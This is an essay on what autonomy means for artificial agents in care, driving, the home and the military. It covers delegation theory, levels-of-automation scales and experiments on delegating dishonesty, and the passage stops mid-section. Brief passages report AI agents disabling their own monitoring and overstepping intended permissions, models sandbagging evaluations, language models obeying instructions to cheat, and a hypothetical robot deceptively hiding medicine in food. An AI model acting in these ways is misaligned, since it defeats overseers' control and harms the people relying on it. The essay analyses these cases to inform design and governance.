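# Autonomy for Artificial Agents: Delegating Decisions in Healthcare, Traffic, the Home and the Military

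## What does it mean to call a machine autonomous?

An artificial agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. People now delegate to such agents decisions that clinicians, drivers, householders or soldiers used to make, and they commonly call the agents autonomous. Philosophers and engineers use that word differently, and mixing up the two meanings causes much confusion about what machines may decide.

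Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the healthcare example of an app that monitors a patient's mental health and treats an ambiguous message as a warning of self-harm. On the road, Tesla's FSD Supervised steers, picks lanes and handles intersections on the way to a destination the driver has chosen (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). At home, a Roomba robot vacuum computes its next turn from its latest sensor readings. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) discusses a military drone that selects targets and fires under conditions its programmers set.

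One could describe all four machines without the word "autonomous" by listing what each one does. Calling them autonomous adds a claim about who decides what happens next, and can also imply a much larger claim about freedom.

### Moral and technical autonomy

The word "autonomy" combines the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and it began as a political idea, the self-determination of city-states, according to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026). In Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, an autonomous being gives itself the law that it follows. Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate this by comparing a leaf, which turns towards the sun because of a law of nature, with a person who keeps a promise, who acts on a conception of what the law requires and could have chosen otherwise. On this view, only beings that can be expected to act in the second way are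 moral beings. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, add that Kantian self-government requires some form of consciousness, so they leave it out of their own model of artificial agents.

Technical autonomy is the more modest ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. But hardly anyone would call a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers autonomous, even though it runs without help. For Johnson and Verdicchio, a machine is autonomous to the extent that its course of action takes shape at run time, from conditions in its environment and without human intervention. The programmer of the prime-number printer settles every step while writing the code. A trading program, by contrast, might have the job of buying shares in the best available company. Its code contains the criteria for "best", but the purchase depends on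 data that arrive while the program runs. If two companies tie, a version that breaks the tie itself, by alphabetical order or a random number, is more autonomous than one that messages its user and waits for an answer. Sensors therefore tend to add autonomy. A garden sprinkler with a humidity sensor can stay off after heavy rain, whereas the owner of one on a timer has to switch it off.

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo distinguish behavioural from constitutive autonomy in *Autonomy*, a review of work on artificial life. Popa, who borrows the distinction, explains that behavioural autonomy concerns how a system functions in relation to its environment and programming, while constitutive autonomy concerns whether it maintains itself as living things do. Within behavioural autonomy, Popa finds a weak and a strong engineering usage. The weak usage requires only that a system function without human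 intervention, so it includes a chatbot that matches each input to a fixed list of replies. The strong usage covers systems that pursue goals under varying conditions, or even set goals. A mental-health app is autonomous in this stronger sense if it can recognise warning signs that nobody had listed for it.

*A model of autonomy for artificial agents* (Idskes, 2016), a University of Twente thesis, names healthcare, traffic, the household and the military as four areas where artificial agents have taken over human tasks. Idskes wants a model of autonomy for agents in open and uncontrolled environments, such as streets or homes, where designers cannot list events in advance. Because people determine the agents' goals, Idskes first sets aside the Kantian requirement that agents formulate and follow their own moral laws. The agents instead need to make decisions that reach those goals, which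 Idskes models as anticipating possible futures and selecting the most desirable. Because these decisions affect human beings, Idskes also requires that the agents be able to make moral decisions. The model is meant to fulfil the moral responsibility of the agents' designers.

The first step seems right as far as it goes, since an agent that receives its goal from people does not have to work out for itself what is worth pursuing. But a goal rarely determines how the agent should act. Popa's app is meant to encourage people in distress to seek help, and that goal does not settle how many false alarms are acceptable. The designers in Popa's example decide this by having the software overestimate the risk when the evidence is unclear. In an uncontrolled environment, designers cannot decide every such trade-off beforehand, so the agent will face some that nobody has ruled on. Idskes's demand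 for moral decision-making is therefore very important, because it requires the agent to use some of the judgement in choosing means that the argument had removed from the choice of goals.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Technical autonomy has at least two components. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can do a task without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control while doing it. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) trace both components to everyday speech. People call a person autonomous if they can live without assistance, and a region autonomous if no outside power runs it.

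The early NASA Mars rovers were high in self-sufficiency and low in self-directedness. They could do more on their own than NASA let them do. Because a failure would have been very expensive, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. That is perhaps a little too critical, since close control may have been sensible for an expensive vehicle on another planet.

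Over-trust is the reverse error, in which people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A thermostat works well in a house without supervision, but Bradshaw and colleagues point out that the same device was never meant to serve as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Left alone there, it would have as much freedom as before but could no longer do the work. No machine or person performs competently in every situation. Self-sufficiency is always relative to a task and a setting, which is why Bradshaw and colleagues regard "autonomous system", used without qualification, as a misnomer.

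On this view, designers should give a machine more freedom as it becomes able to use it. But a machine well matched to its task can still be miserable to work with if it gives people no sign of what it is doing or will do next. David Woods, one of the co-authors, calls such capable but uncommunicative machinery "strong silent automation".

### Agency, capability and automation

Autonomy is easily confused with three neighbouring ideas.

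Computer scientists apply the word "agent" to almost anything that perceives and acts. Philosophers usually define agency as the capacity to act intentionally, and *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) starts from this definition. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe an agent more plainly, as something that matters can be *up to*. For example, it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but it is not up to a Mars rover whether it explores. They grant that some machines have technical autonomy, in the sense of being self-driven, such as robotic laboratories that form hypotheses, run experiments and use the results to form new hypotheses. But they don't consider these machines agents, because people prescribe what the machines end up doing.

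Other writers define agency differently. Popa allows artificial systems a kind of agency but denies that it is moral agency. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a minimum that a thermostat does not meet, consisting of five elements: standing intentions, perception, some appraisal of what matters in a situation, constraints on behaviour, and revision through feedback. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency that its experiments vary.

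*Defining AI Agents* (2026), following earlier work by Feng and colleagues, distinguishes capability from autonomy. Capability is how well a system performs, measured by benchmark results, and autonomy is the degree to which it acts without the user's involvement. A designer can set one independently of the other, for instance by making a very capable program stop for approval at every step. Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, and the compendium recommends measuring how much involvement an agent requests from its user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for use within a large company, likewise rates an agent's technical abilities separately from the autonomy the company permits it. NASA's engineers in effect made the same distinction when they limited what the rovers could do on their own.

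Automation is the broadest of the three ideas. Any machine that takes over the steps of a task automates it, including the prime-number printer. Kaber, whose account *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) summarises, ties autonomy to viability, independence and self-governance rather than to a high degree of automation. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) reports a related complaint from philosophers, that engineers who talk of autonomous vehicles confuse autonomous beings with automatons. Strictly speaking, an autonomous being prescribes the rules that govern its actions, while an automaton moves as its program dictates. Spiegel is not convinced that the boundary is sharp, because learning algorithms run quite independently of their programmers and users. This distinguishes them from simple automatons such as coffee machines,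 whether or not they count as autonomous.

### Does the word mislead?

Several critics would prefer engineers to use the word "autonomous" less, or at least more carefully. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, object to using it for both description and evaluation. Calling a robot autonomous in the technical sense describes how it works, while calling a person autonomous usually implies something about how others ought to treat them. People who use one word for both risk moving from a fact about a machine to a conclusion about its standing without noticing. Funk and Coeckelbergh prefer to regard robots as tools, on a line that runs from the hand axe through the weaving machine to the social robot. Full autonomy is a hypothetical category at the far end of that line, and no current robot belongs to it.

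Johnson and Verdicchio argue that when people who do not know how computers work are told a machine has autonomy, they will imagine that it has free will and private interests, and conclude that programming cannot control it. The word also encourages what they call sociotechnical blindness, a failure to see the people who fund, design, launch and monitor the machine. They respond to the fear by pointing to the limits of real devices. A Roomba's path is hard to predict, but it will not climb the wall, because it lacks the parts. Microsoft's Twitter bot learned racial slurs from users, but it did not learn unrelated tasks such as internet banking.

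This reassurance was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because it depends on the machine being able to do only a short list of things, and some agents are no longer limited in that way. *Separating Capability from Permission* describes agents that receive loose instructions such as "analyze this dataset" and then write and execute their own code. Human designers still set limits on such an agent, but knowing that it can only do what its software allows is not very informative. The point about hidden people has held up better. Popa argues that an artificial system may set its own sub-goals, but these serve a higher goal that people chose, so its autonomy always depends on human autonomy.

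*AI Narrative Breakdown* goes furthest and proposes replacing the term "autonomous driving" with "automated driving". One of its reasons is that AI contributes only object detection and usability improvements to such cars and plays no part in high-level functions. That claim does not fit FSD Supervised, an end-to-end system that performs the entire driving task once the driver has entered a destination.

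A good reply to all of these critics is that the word marks a real difference in who decides. When the two trading programs meet the same tie, a person chooses the company in one case and no person does at that moment in the other, whether or not the program has anything like a will. Wheeler's handbook chapter *Autonomy* separates two notions for this reason. In the demanding sense, an autonomous agent arrives at its own life-plan and revises it in the light of experience. In the milder sense, a system is autonomous when people cede control to it to a significant degree within some domain, as they do with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. A machine can make a decision on which someone's life depends without having a life-plan. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) similarly treats the numbered levels of driving automation as grading which decisions the machine makes, within what bounds,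 and who is responsible for failure. The passenger picks the destination at every level. The critics are therefore right about the adjective used alone, but their case is much weaker when the speaker also names the decision and the conditions.

Ferreira proposes a more drastic change to the definition, under which an agent is autonomous when nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable record of what it may do on that person's behalf. A car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is therefore a delegated agent, not an autonomous one, however well it drives. Neither the source of an agent's goals nor its ownership matters, so an agent is autonomous if its maker writes its goals but keeps no authority over how it pursues them, even if somebody owns it and can switch it off.

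Ferreira's scheme has the merit of putting authority first, and it fits the ordinary facts that someone sent the drone and someone bought the Roomba. Oddly, though, it puts a car that needs rescuing every few minutes in the same class as a car that never does, so long as the owner can override both, while it counts a program that plays games against itself as autonomous. Ferreira can still describe the difference between the cars as one of operational self-sufficiency. But most people are asking about that difference when they ask how autonomous a car is, so technical autonomy remains the more useful sense for comparing machines. The term "delegated" adds information about the people behind them.

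### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes people's role while the machine works. The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant program that drafts a report but may not send it until its user confirms, so the user is in the loop for sending. A person is *on the loop* if they can watch and intervene but the machine proceeds without waiting for them. The driver in FSD Supervised has this role, and must watch the road and take control instantly if the car hesitates or behaves unexpectedly. A person is *out of the loop* if they neither approve the machine's actions nor supervise them. NASA built its Remote Agent Architecture for such conditions, because a distant spacecraft could not have responded to an urgent problem in time if it had to wait for a signal to travel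 to Earth and back.

Some arrangements fit these labels badly. In conditional driving automation, a person may do something other than drive but must be able to take back control, so for much of the trip they are on call without watching the road. Improving the car's reasoning does not remove this ambiguity. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) notes that flexible reasoning does not determine who performs the driving task or who serves as the fallback.

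The labels also fit single decisions better than whole machines. The driver who is on the loop for steering alone chooses the destination. In Johnson and Verdicchio's drone, the program may select the target and fire without anyone approving the shot, but people decide whether to launch the drone and what instructions it carries, and they can call it back to base.

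## What is handed over when a decision is delegated to a machine?

A nurse leaving a patient's flat at six o'clock tells a care robot to see that he takes his evening medicine. Before bedtime the robot will have to decide when to bring the tablet, what to do if he is asleep, and whether to ask again if he refuses, none of which the nurse has specified. As with the drone, it helps to consider each decision separately. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a 1999 symposium paper by Falcone and Castelfranchi, offers a theory for doing this.

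### Tasks, reliance and agreement

In this theory, one agent delegates to another when it needs or likes something the other does and makes that action part of its own plan. It delegates a task, written as a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should produce. Delegating either part also delegates the other. If the nurse asks the robot to carry a tablet to the bedroom, she also delegates some result of that action. If she asks only for the result, she also delegates at least one action that leads to it, even if she does not know which.

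Weak delegation involves no request. Suppose the care company has already set the robot to bring the tablet every night at eight, and the patient's daughter, who used to phone to remind him, stops phoning. She wants him to take the tablet, believes that the robot can and will see to it in time, and would rather leave it to the robot. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these attitudes together trust. She then decides to rely on the robot and drops her plan to phone. Because all of this happens in her head, weak delegation is easy to overlook, and nobody will think to tell her if the company changes the schedule.

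Strict delegation rests on an agreement. The nurse makes a request, the robot takes on the task, and both believe that the robot is now committed to her. The agreement also entitles the robot to act, meaning that both know the nurse has committed herself not to oppose the action or be surprised by it. A robot that stores a request and replies "OK" meets only the outward part of this definition, and whether it has beliefs or commitments is disputed. In practice, it is probably enough for the robot to keep the task on its list and report when it cannot do it. But the nurse shouldn't assume that the robot will do everything a colleague who had said yes would do, such as mention a rash it happens to see.

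### Closed and open delegation

The nurse can specify the task in more or less detail. In closed delegation, she spells out the steps: at eight, take the white tablet from the third compartment, carry it to the bedroom with a glass of water, and put both on the table. In open delegation, she specifies only a result, for example that he takes the tablet by bedtime, and the robot has to work out how to achieve it. She can also leave the robot to decide whether to act. If she tells it, "If he seems to be in pain, give him one of the others," the robot has to work out what counts as seeming to be in pain.

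An open request hands over the physical job, along with finding a plan, carrying it out and sometimes choosing between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the decisions that pass to the agent "discretion".

Delegators sometimes leave the means open because they are busy or because the agent has more skill. The nurse also does so because at six o'clock she cannot know what the flat will be like at eight. The patient may be asleep in a chair or on the phone, or he may have knocked over the water. Complete instructions would have to cover every such event, and the robot will have the relevant facts when she does not. Falcone and Castelfranchi regard this lack of local, up-to-date knowledge as the fundamental reason for open delegation. In their view, delegation to an autonomous agent is always somewhat open, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. For example,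 a robot told to "put the glass on the table" may still have to work out how to steer around a chair.

The same lack of knowledge makes surprises more likely. With closed instructions, the nurse can more or less predict what a robot will do, and the typical failure is a step that no longer makes sense, like leaving a tablet beside a sleeping man. With an open request, the robot's behaviour depends on facts she has not seen and on how its software interprets her words. It is unclear, for example, whether "see that he takes it" allows the robot to wake him or to ask six times. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept this as a drawback of ability, because the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between options, the less passively it obeys and the more likely it is to do something the delegator did not expect. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*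 (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as giving them wider permission than anyone had intended.

Whether the request is closed or open, the nurse has four options for checking. She can phone the patient at nine, let the robot confirm its own success, ask a neighbour to look in, or do without a check. On Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, the robot's autonomy increases as the task becomes less specified, as more decisions pass to the robot, and as the nurse gives up checking or leaves it to the robot. She may also trust the robot with only part of the task, relying on it to find the patient but checking for herself whether he has swallowed.

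### Help beyond the request

An agent that can work out the purpose of a request may do something different from what was asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five kinds of help. To compare them, suppose the nurse asks the agent to take the tablet and a glass of water to the bedroom at eight so that the patient takes the tablet.

In *literal help*, the robot does exactly what it was asked to do. This can fail because delegators often know too little to ask for the right thing. If a nurse asks the robot to take a tablet to a patient's bedroom, but the patient has moved to the living room, the robot leaves the tablet in the empty bedroom and the patient doesn't get it.

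In *overhelp*, the agent does more than it was asked to do but leaves the delegator's plan unchanged. For example, the nurse intends to enter the dose in the care record later, and the robot enters it for her. If she then enters it as well, the record shows two doses. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat such cases as failures of coordination, in which one party changes its share of a plan without considering the rest.

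*Critical help* achieves the requested result by a different action. For example, if the patient dislikes water, the robot might bring grapefruit juice, and the patient takes the tablet with that. The nurse, however, knows that grapefruit juice alters the effect of this drug. The conflict is about the result, which the robot's software wrongly classifies as a success.

In *critical overhelp*, the machine changes the delegated task and also does more than it was asked to do. For example, a robot sees the patient yawning at seven, so it gives him his tablet an hour early and brings his bedtime dose forward too. A night carer who arrives at ten to give that dose may then give it a second time.

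In *hyper-critical help* the agent serves an interest that the delegator had not considered, and neither performs the requested action nor fully achieves the requested result. For example, the robot finds the patient dizzy, withholds the tablet and calls a doctor. This could be the best decision, but the nurse may still object that withholding a prescribed medicine is not up to the robot. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a conflict of role and status, and it can arise even when the outcome is good.

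They expect people to settle most of these conflicts quickly, since the agent means to help and the delegator usually expects some initiative. Experiments with robots have had more mixed results. In *Redefining User Expectations*, Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2024) had a small humanoid robot called Nao choose museum exhibitions for visitors, and varied how freely it interpreted their requests. As the robot's autonomy rose, visitors became more satisfied with the tour but less satisfied with the robot. In a home-robot experiment by Chanseau at the University of Hertfordshire, participants considered booking a doctor's appointment the most critical of four tasks. They did not want the robot to choose the date, because that made them feel infantilised. People can evidently resent help that serves them well, which supports treating role as a separate source of conflict.

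The theory measures help against the delegator's goals, which is a serious limitation in care, where the delegator may not be the person receiving the care. If a patient refuses a tablet and the robot crushes it into his yoghurt, this is critical help to a nurse who wanted the tablet taken, but it deceives the patient about what he is eating. Ferreira distinguishes the owner, here the care company, which keeps the robot running and can shut it down, from the delegator, here the nurse, who assigns the task, and the principal, for whom the robot acts. If the principal is the patient, hiding the tablet is not help of any kind. Somebody therefore has to settle whose goals count before asking how much initiative the robot should show.

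### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately leave out agents with goals of their own. Economists and organisation theorists study that case as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent with different motives. The agent may put its own interests first or withhold information. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) describes delegation as a trade of control for expertise. Principals delegate because they lack the time, skill or information to do everything themselves, and for the same reason they cannot fully supervise the agent.

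A care robot may not have motives. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, holds that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although researchers have caught some advanced models deliberately underperforming on evaluations. But a similar divergence can arise without any motive if designers give the machine an imperfect objective. For example, if the manufacturer trains the robot to maximise the number of empty medicine cups, a tablet tipped into the sink scores as well as one that the patient swallows.

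In the DeepMind framework, delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing a job into parts. In the medicine case, authority is permission to open the medicine cabinet, responsibility is the duty to see that the patient takes the tablet, and accountability is having to answer for it if he does not. One can easily be transferred without the others. For example, a nurse who forgets to give the robot the cabinet code has handed over a duty without the power to fulfil it. Accountability is the hardest of the three to transfer, because it is unclear how a robot could answer for anything, and people may then disagree about who should.

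According to Tomašev and colleagues, how much to hand over depends on the features of the task. They list eleven, of which three bear most directly on safety. Criticality is how bad a failure would be, verifiability is how much effort it takes to check the result, and reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. They would give an agent standing permissions for routine tasks with low criticality and high reversibility. In high-stakes settings such as healthcare, an agent would get permission only for the task at hand and only while it lasts, with human approval where appropriate. If a reversible step fails, the system may reassign it automatically, but if an irreversible and critical task fails, the system must stop at once or call in a human.

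Suppose the robot sorts the patient's tablets into a weekly box in the afternoon and hands him one to swallow in the evening. The nurse can fix a wrong tablet in the box in a minute, but she cannot take back one he has swallowed. Under the framework, the robot could sort the box with a standing permission, as long as someone checks the box, and could redo the work if it fails the check. Handing him the tablet would need permission for that particular dose, and perhaps the nurse's approval by phone.

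This seems right, but the jobs are less distinct than they look. A mistake made while sorting the box in the afternoon can be corrected only until eight that evening, so reversibility helps little unless someone checks the box before then.

The rule for irreversible tasks has a different weakness. It works best when stopping is safe. Suppose the robot cannot identify the tablet and the nurse does not answer her phone. If the robot stops, the patient misses a dose, which for some medicines also does lasting harm. The robot's designers then have to compare how likely and how bad each outcome is, rather than rely on a general preference for stopping.

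Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegator should hand over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and should otherwise keep splitting it until each part can be verified. This is difficult when the task is giving a patient medication. A scanner can confirm that the right tablet left the box, and a camera can confirm that it reached the patient. It is harder to establish whether he swallowed it, since he may be holding it under his tongue. It is harder still to establish whether he took it willingly, and no sensor could detect that however far the task were split.

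### Chains of delegation

Agents can also delegate to other agents. Before bringing the tablet, the robot might ask a pharmacy's program whether the tablet is safe to take with the patient's new antibiotic. The nurse has no agreement with that program and cannot check it directly. Under the DeepMind framework, the robot remains accountable to her for the whole task, including the part it delegated, and must supply evidence that it checked the program's answer. It should also pass on only the permissions the program needs, which include access to the patient's list of medicines but not the code to the cabinet.

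Falcone and Castelfranchi had already noticed that when each agent in such an arrangement sees only its own part of a plan and chooses its own means, the agents together can carry out a plan that nobody knows in full. Tomašev and colleagues worry about what gets lost as instructions are passed between agents. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think. A nurse's "see that he takes it" might reach a talking pill dispenser as "repeat the reminder until the cup is empty". Each instruction is acceptable by itself, but the patient could end up listening to reminders all evening.

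One proposed remedy is to build agents that query a request when it is permitted but ambiguous. Another is what Tomašev and colleagues call a liability firebreak, a point in the chain of delegation where an agent must either accept liability for everything that follows or stop and get fresh authority from the human at the top. A robot can reasonably stop, but accepting liability makes sense mainly for a company, which has money and can be sued. Each agent that accepts liability will therefore probably need a company to answer for it.

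Mateescu argues that delegation is legitimate only if users authorise particular activities, rather than just accepting a platform's general terms, and can withdraw that authority. The delegation must also have a limited scope, and users must be able to reconstruct what the agent did, contest it, and retain the practical skills to judge it. Hardly any of these conditions hold for the daughter who stopped phoning, who depends on the robot even though she is not its user. She authorised nothing and has no way to find out what happened at eight.

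### Open instructions and dishonesty

The delegators discussed so far have clear, decent intentions and want them carried out. Some delegators would rather not state their intentions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on this possibility.

The basic task was a die-rolling game. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so a report of six paid six cents whatever the die had shown. In study 1, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to report for them in one of three ways. In study 2, with 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose to report for themselves, and about half delegated. The honesty rates were very similar in the two studies. The rates for study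 2 exclude people who chose not to delegate.

| Way of reporting | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reports the rolls | Every report matches the roll | About 95% |
| Participant writes a rule for each of the six possible rolls | Every rule gives the true number | About 75% |
| Participant picks one of three data sets to train the program | Picking the set with accurate reports | About 50% |
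| Participant sets a goal on a seven-point dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. People have to spell out the lie when they write the rule "if the die shows one, report six", but they can leave the method to the program when they turn a dial towards profit.

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the rules are closed delegation and the dial is open delegation. I think the 15% figure is weak evidence that open delegation makes people dishonest, because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, and people choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time.

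The direction of the effect is better supported. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

In a third study, which complicates the link with openness, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. Written instructions can be as open as a dial setting, yet by the participants' own classification only about 25% of the instructions asked for any cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Leaving the means open is therefore not enough to produce the effect. It seems to depend on whether people can get a dishonest result without putting it into words, as they can with a dial but mostly can't when writing instructions. Delegation itself may also have some effect, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even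 when participants had to specify every rule, a drop that Köbis and colleagues had not predicted.

Human and machine agents differed more in their responses than in the requests they received. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models, all since superseded, carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and about 60% in a tax game, where under-reporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instruction, reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

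Other experiments suggest that the effect of delegation depends on the situation. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation increased cooperation in a game where group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to choose the human agents who would give away the least.

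Games played for a few cents cannot predict how a care company will behave, but the same mechanism can easily arise in care. A manager can set the robot to maximise the number of doses taken without ever writing "put pressure on patients who refuse". A human carer might object to that policy, while a robot may carry it out. The nurse can avoid much of this by ruling out certain methods and leaving the rest to the robot, for example by saying, "See that he takes his medicine, but don't wake him, don't hide it in his food, and if he says no, call me."

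## Can degrees of autonomy be put on a scale?

The nurse's robot is allowed to choose when to bring the tablet, but not to wake the patient or hide the tablet in his food. A single number for how autonomous the robot is would be convenient for a hospital that wanted to compare it with other robots, or for a regulator that wanted one rule for all of them. Engineers have proposed such scales since the 1970s. A typical scale is an ordered list of levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything.

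### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known list of levels of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remote-controlled vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. Computers could not yet do this work alone, but they could take over parts of it from an operator on a ship. Sheridan explains in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were a response to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

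Most writers cite a shorter version, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made standard. Suppose an operator wants a robot arm to pick up a lost camera, and someone or something has to decide where the arm should grip it.

| Level | What the computer does | Picking up the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action | The operator studies the picture and moves the arm |
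| 2 | Offers all the options | It displays every grip the arm could manage |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It displays the three best grips |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends the handle |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It grips the handle once the operator presses "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It grips the handle after ten seconds unless the operator presses "no" |
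| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It grips the handle and reports this |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It reports if the operator enquires |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports only what it classes as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | It recovers whatever it rates as worth recovering |

The step from level 5, where a person is in the loop, to level 6, where a person is on the loop, is a big one. If the operator has left the desk, the arm waits at level 5 but grips the camera at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the arm does the same thing with the camera, and only what the operator is told about it changes. The numbers rank these arrangements but don't measure how far apart they are. They also combine two separate matters, who makes the decision and what the operator is told about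 it.

The 1978 original is more detailed than the short version. At its level 1, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out, so a machine performs the action even at the bottom of the scale. At its level 6, the computer must tell the person in plenty of time to stop it, which is more generous than the short version's limited time for a veto. The original also breaks the levels down into elementary acts, such as getting the options, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the other party, and assigns these to the person or the computer. These entries, which the short version omits, show exactly what changes from one level to the next.

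The difference at level 1 still causes confusion. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026), an interview study, quotes a care worker who wanted a robot to take an order, respond to it, report back and wait for the next one. The study matches this wish to level 1. The original level 1 fits the wish much better than the short version's, in which a person takes every action and the robot has no order to carry out.

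### Four functions instead of one

A single number cannot show that the care worker's robot would do a great deal while deciding almost nothing. Parasuraman and colleagues deal with this by rating four functions separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic. The first is acquiring information, which means sensing and registering data, as when a vehicle sweeps its sonar across the seabed. The second is analysing that information to draw inferences, for instance that an echo comes from a camera and not a rock. The third is choosing an action from the alternatives, and the fourth is carrying it out.

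The model is supposed to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They should first ask how a given level would affect the performance of the people involved, because automation changes people's work and can add coordination tasks. Then they should consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for oil and gas engineers, points out that the levels need not stay fixed. A designer could let the computer take over more of the analysis when the operator is busy and hand it back later.

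A single number can leave out a lot about a robot's autonomy. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes a kitchen robot that people direct with an eye tracker and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. The robot has three autonomy settings. At the middle one, the user picks a landmark and the robot finds its own way there. The lowest and highest settings have roughly the following profiles.

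| Function | Level 1, "assisted teleoperation" | Level 3, "full automation" |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The user watches where the robot is going, while the system records gaze and brain signals | The robot keeps track of its own position, while the system records brain signals |
| Analysing information | Software works out which command the signals represent | Software works out which food or drink the signals represent |
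| Choosing an action | The user chooses the object, the route and each action | The user chooses the food or drink, and the robot chooses the rest |
| Carrying out the action | The robot moves as the user steers and handles objects on command | The robot travels and handles objects by itself |

At level 1, the user keeps near-complete control of the task. But the analysis is highly automated even here, because software has to interpret every brain signal before the robot can act on it, and a misreading could make the robot do something nobody chose. At level 3, which the designers call full automation, the user still decides what to eat, which for many people is the most important decision. Moving from level 1 to level 3 mainly shifts control of the journey and the intermediate steps from the user to the system.

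A profile of the four functions doesn't show who is in charge. Two kitchen robots could match on all four functions even if a carer can stop one and nobody can stop the other. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of clinical robots, recommends reporting authority as a separate dimension: who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable. Its other three dimensions are what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend or explain; and how far the work can proceed without continuous input. The review also sorts clinical robots into four broad levels, and surgical robots have their own level schemes.

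### Autonomy about one thing at a time

Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, replaces the scale with a yes-or-no question for each attribute of an agent. On this account, an agent can be autonomous only with regard to some attribute, meaning a simple, well-defined property such as mobility or the ability to copy itself. The agent must have several policies for using the attribute, choose between them nondeterministically, and be able to change policy while it runs.

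Sanchis built a small program of this kind that travels around a computer network, records who is logged in to each computer and emails the results to its user. It has two travel policies, which are to jump to a random computer or to make a circular tour. Before a move, a deterministic routine selects a policy or continues the current one. A second routine then keeps that policy, switches to random travel or ends the program, with fixed probabilities. The agent is autonomous in its mobility but not in its perception, because it has only one way of perceiving.

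Naming the attribute is a good habit and would prevent some of the confusion over machines like the kitchen robot. The demand for randomness is harder to accept. Sanchis includes it to protect the agent from any recurring form of command, explicit or implicit. But under this requirement, a delivery robot that compares six routes and reliably takes the best one is not autonomous about its route, while a robot that sometimes picks at random is. Most people who delegate a delivery would want the first robot and would say that it chose the route.

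### Five roles for the user

Sheridan and Verplank had in mind an operator at a console, but a person who asks a software agent to research a question may not check on the agent for an hour. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore names each level after the role that remains for the user.

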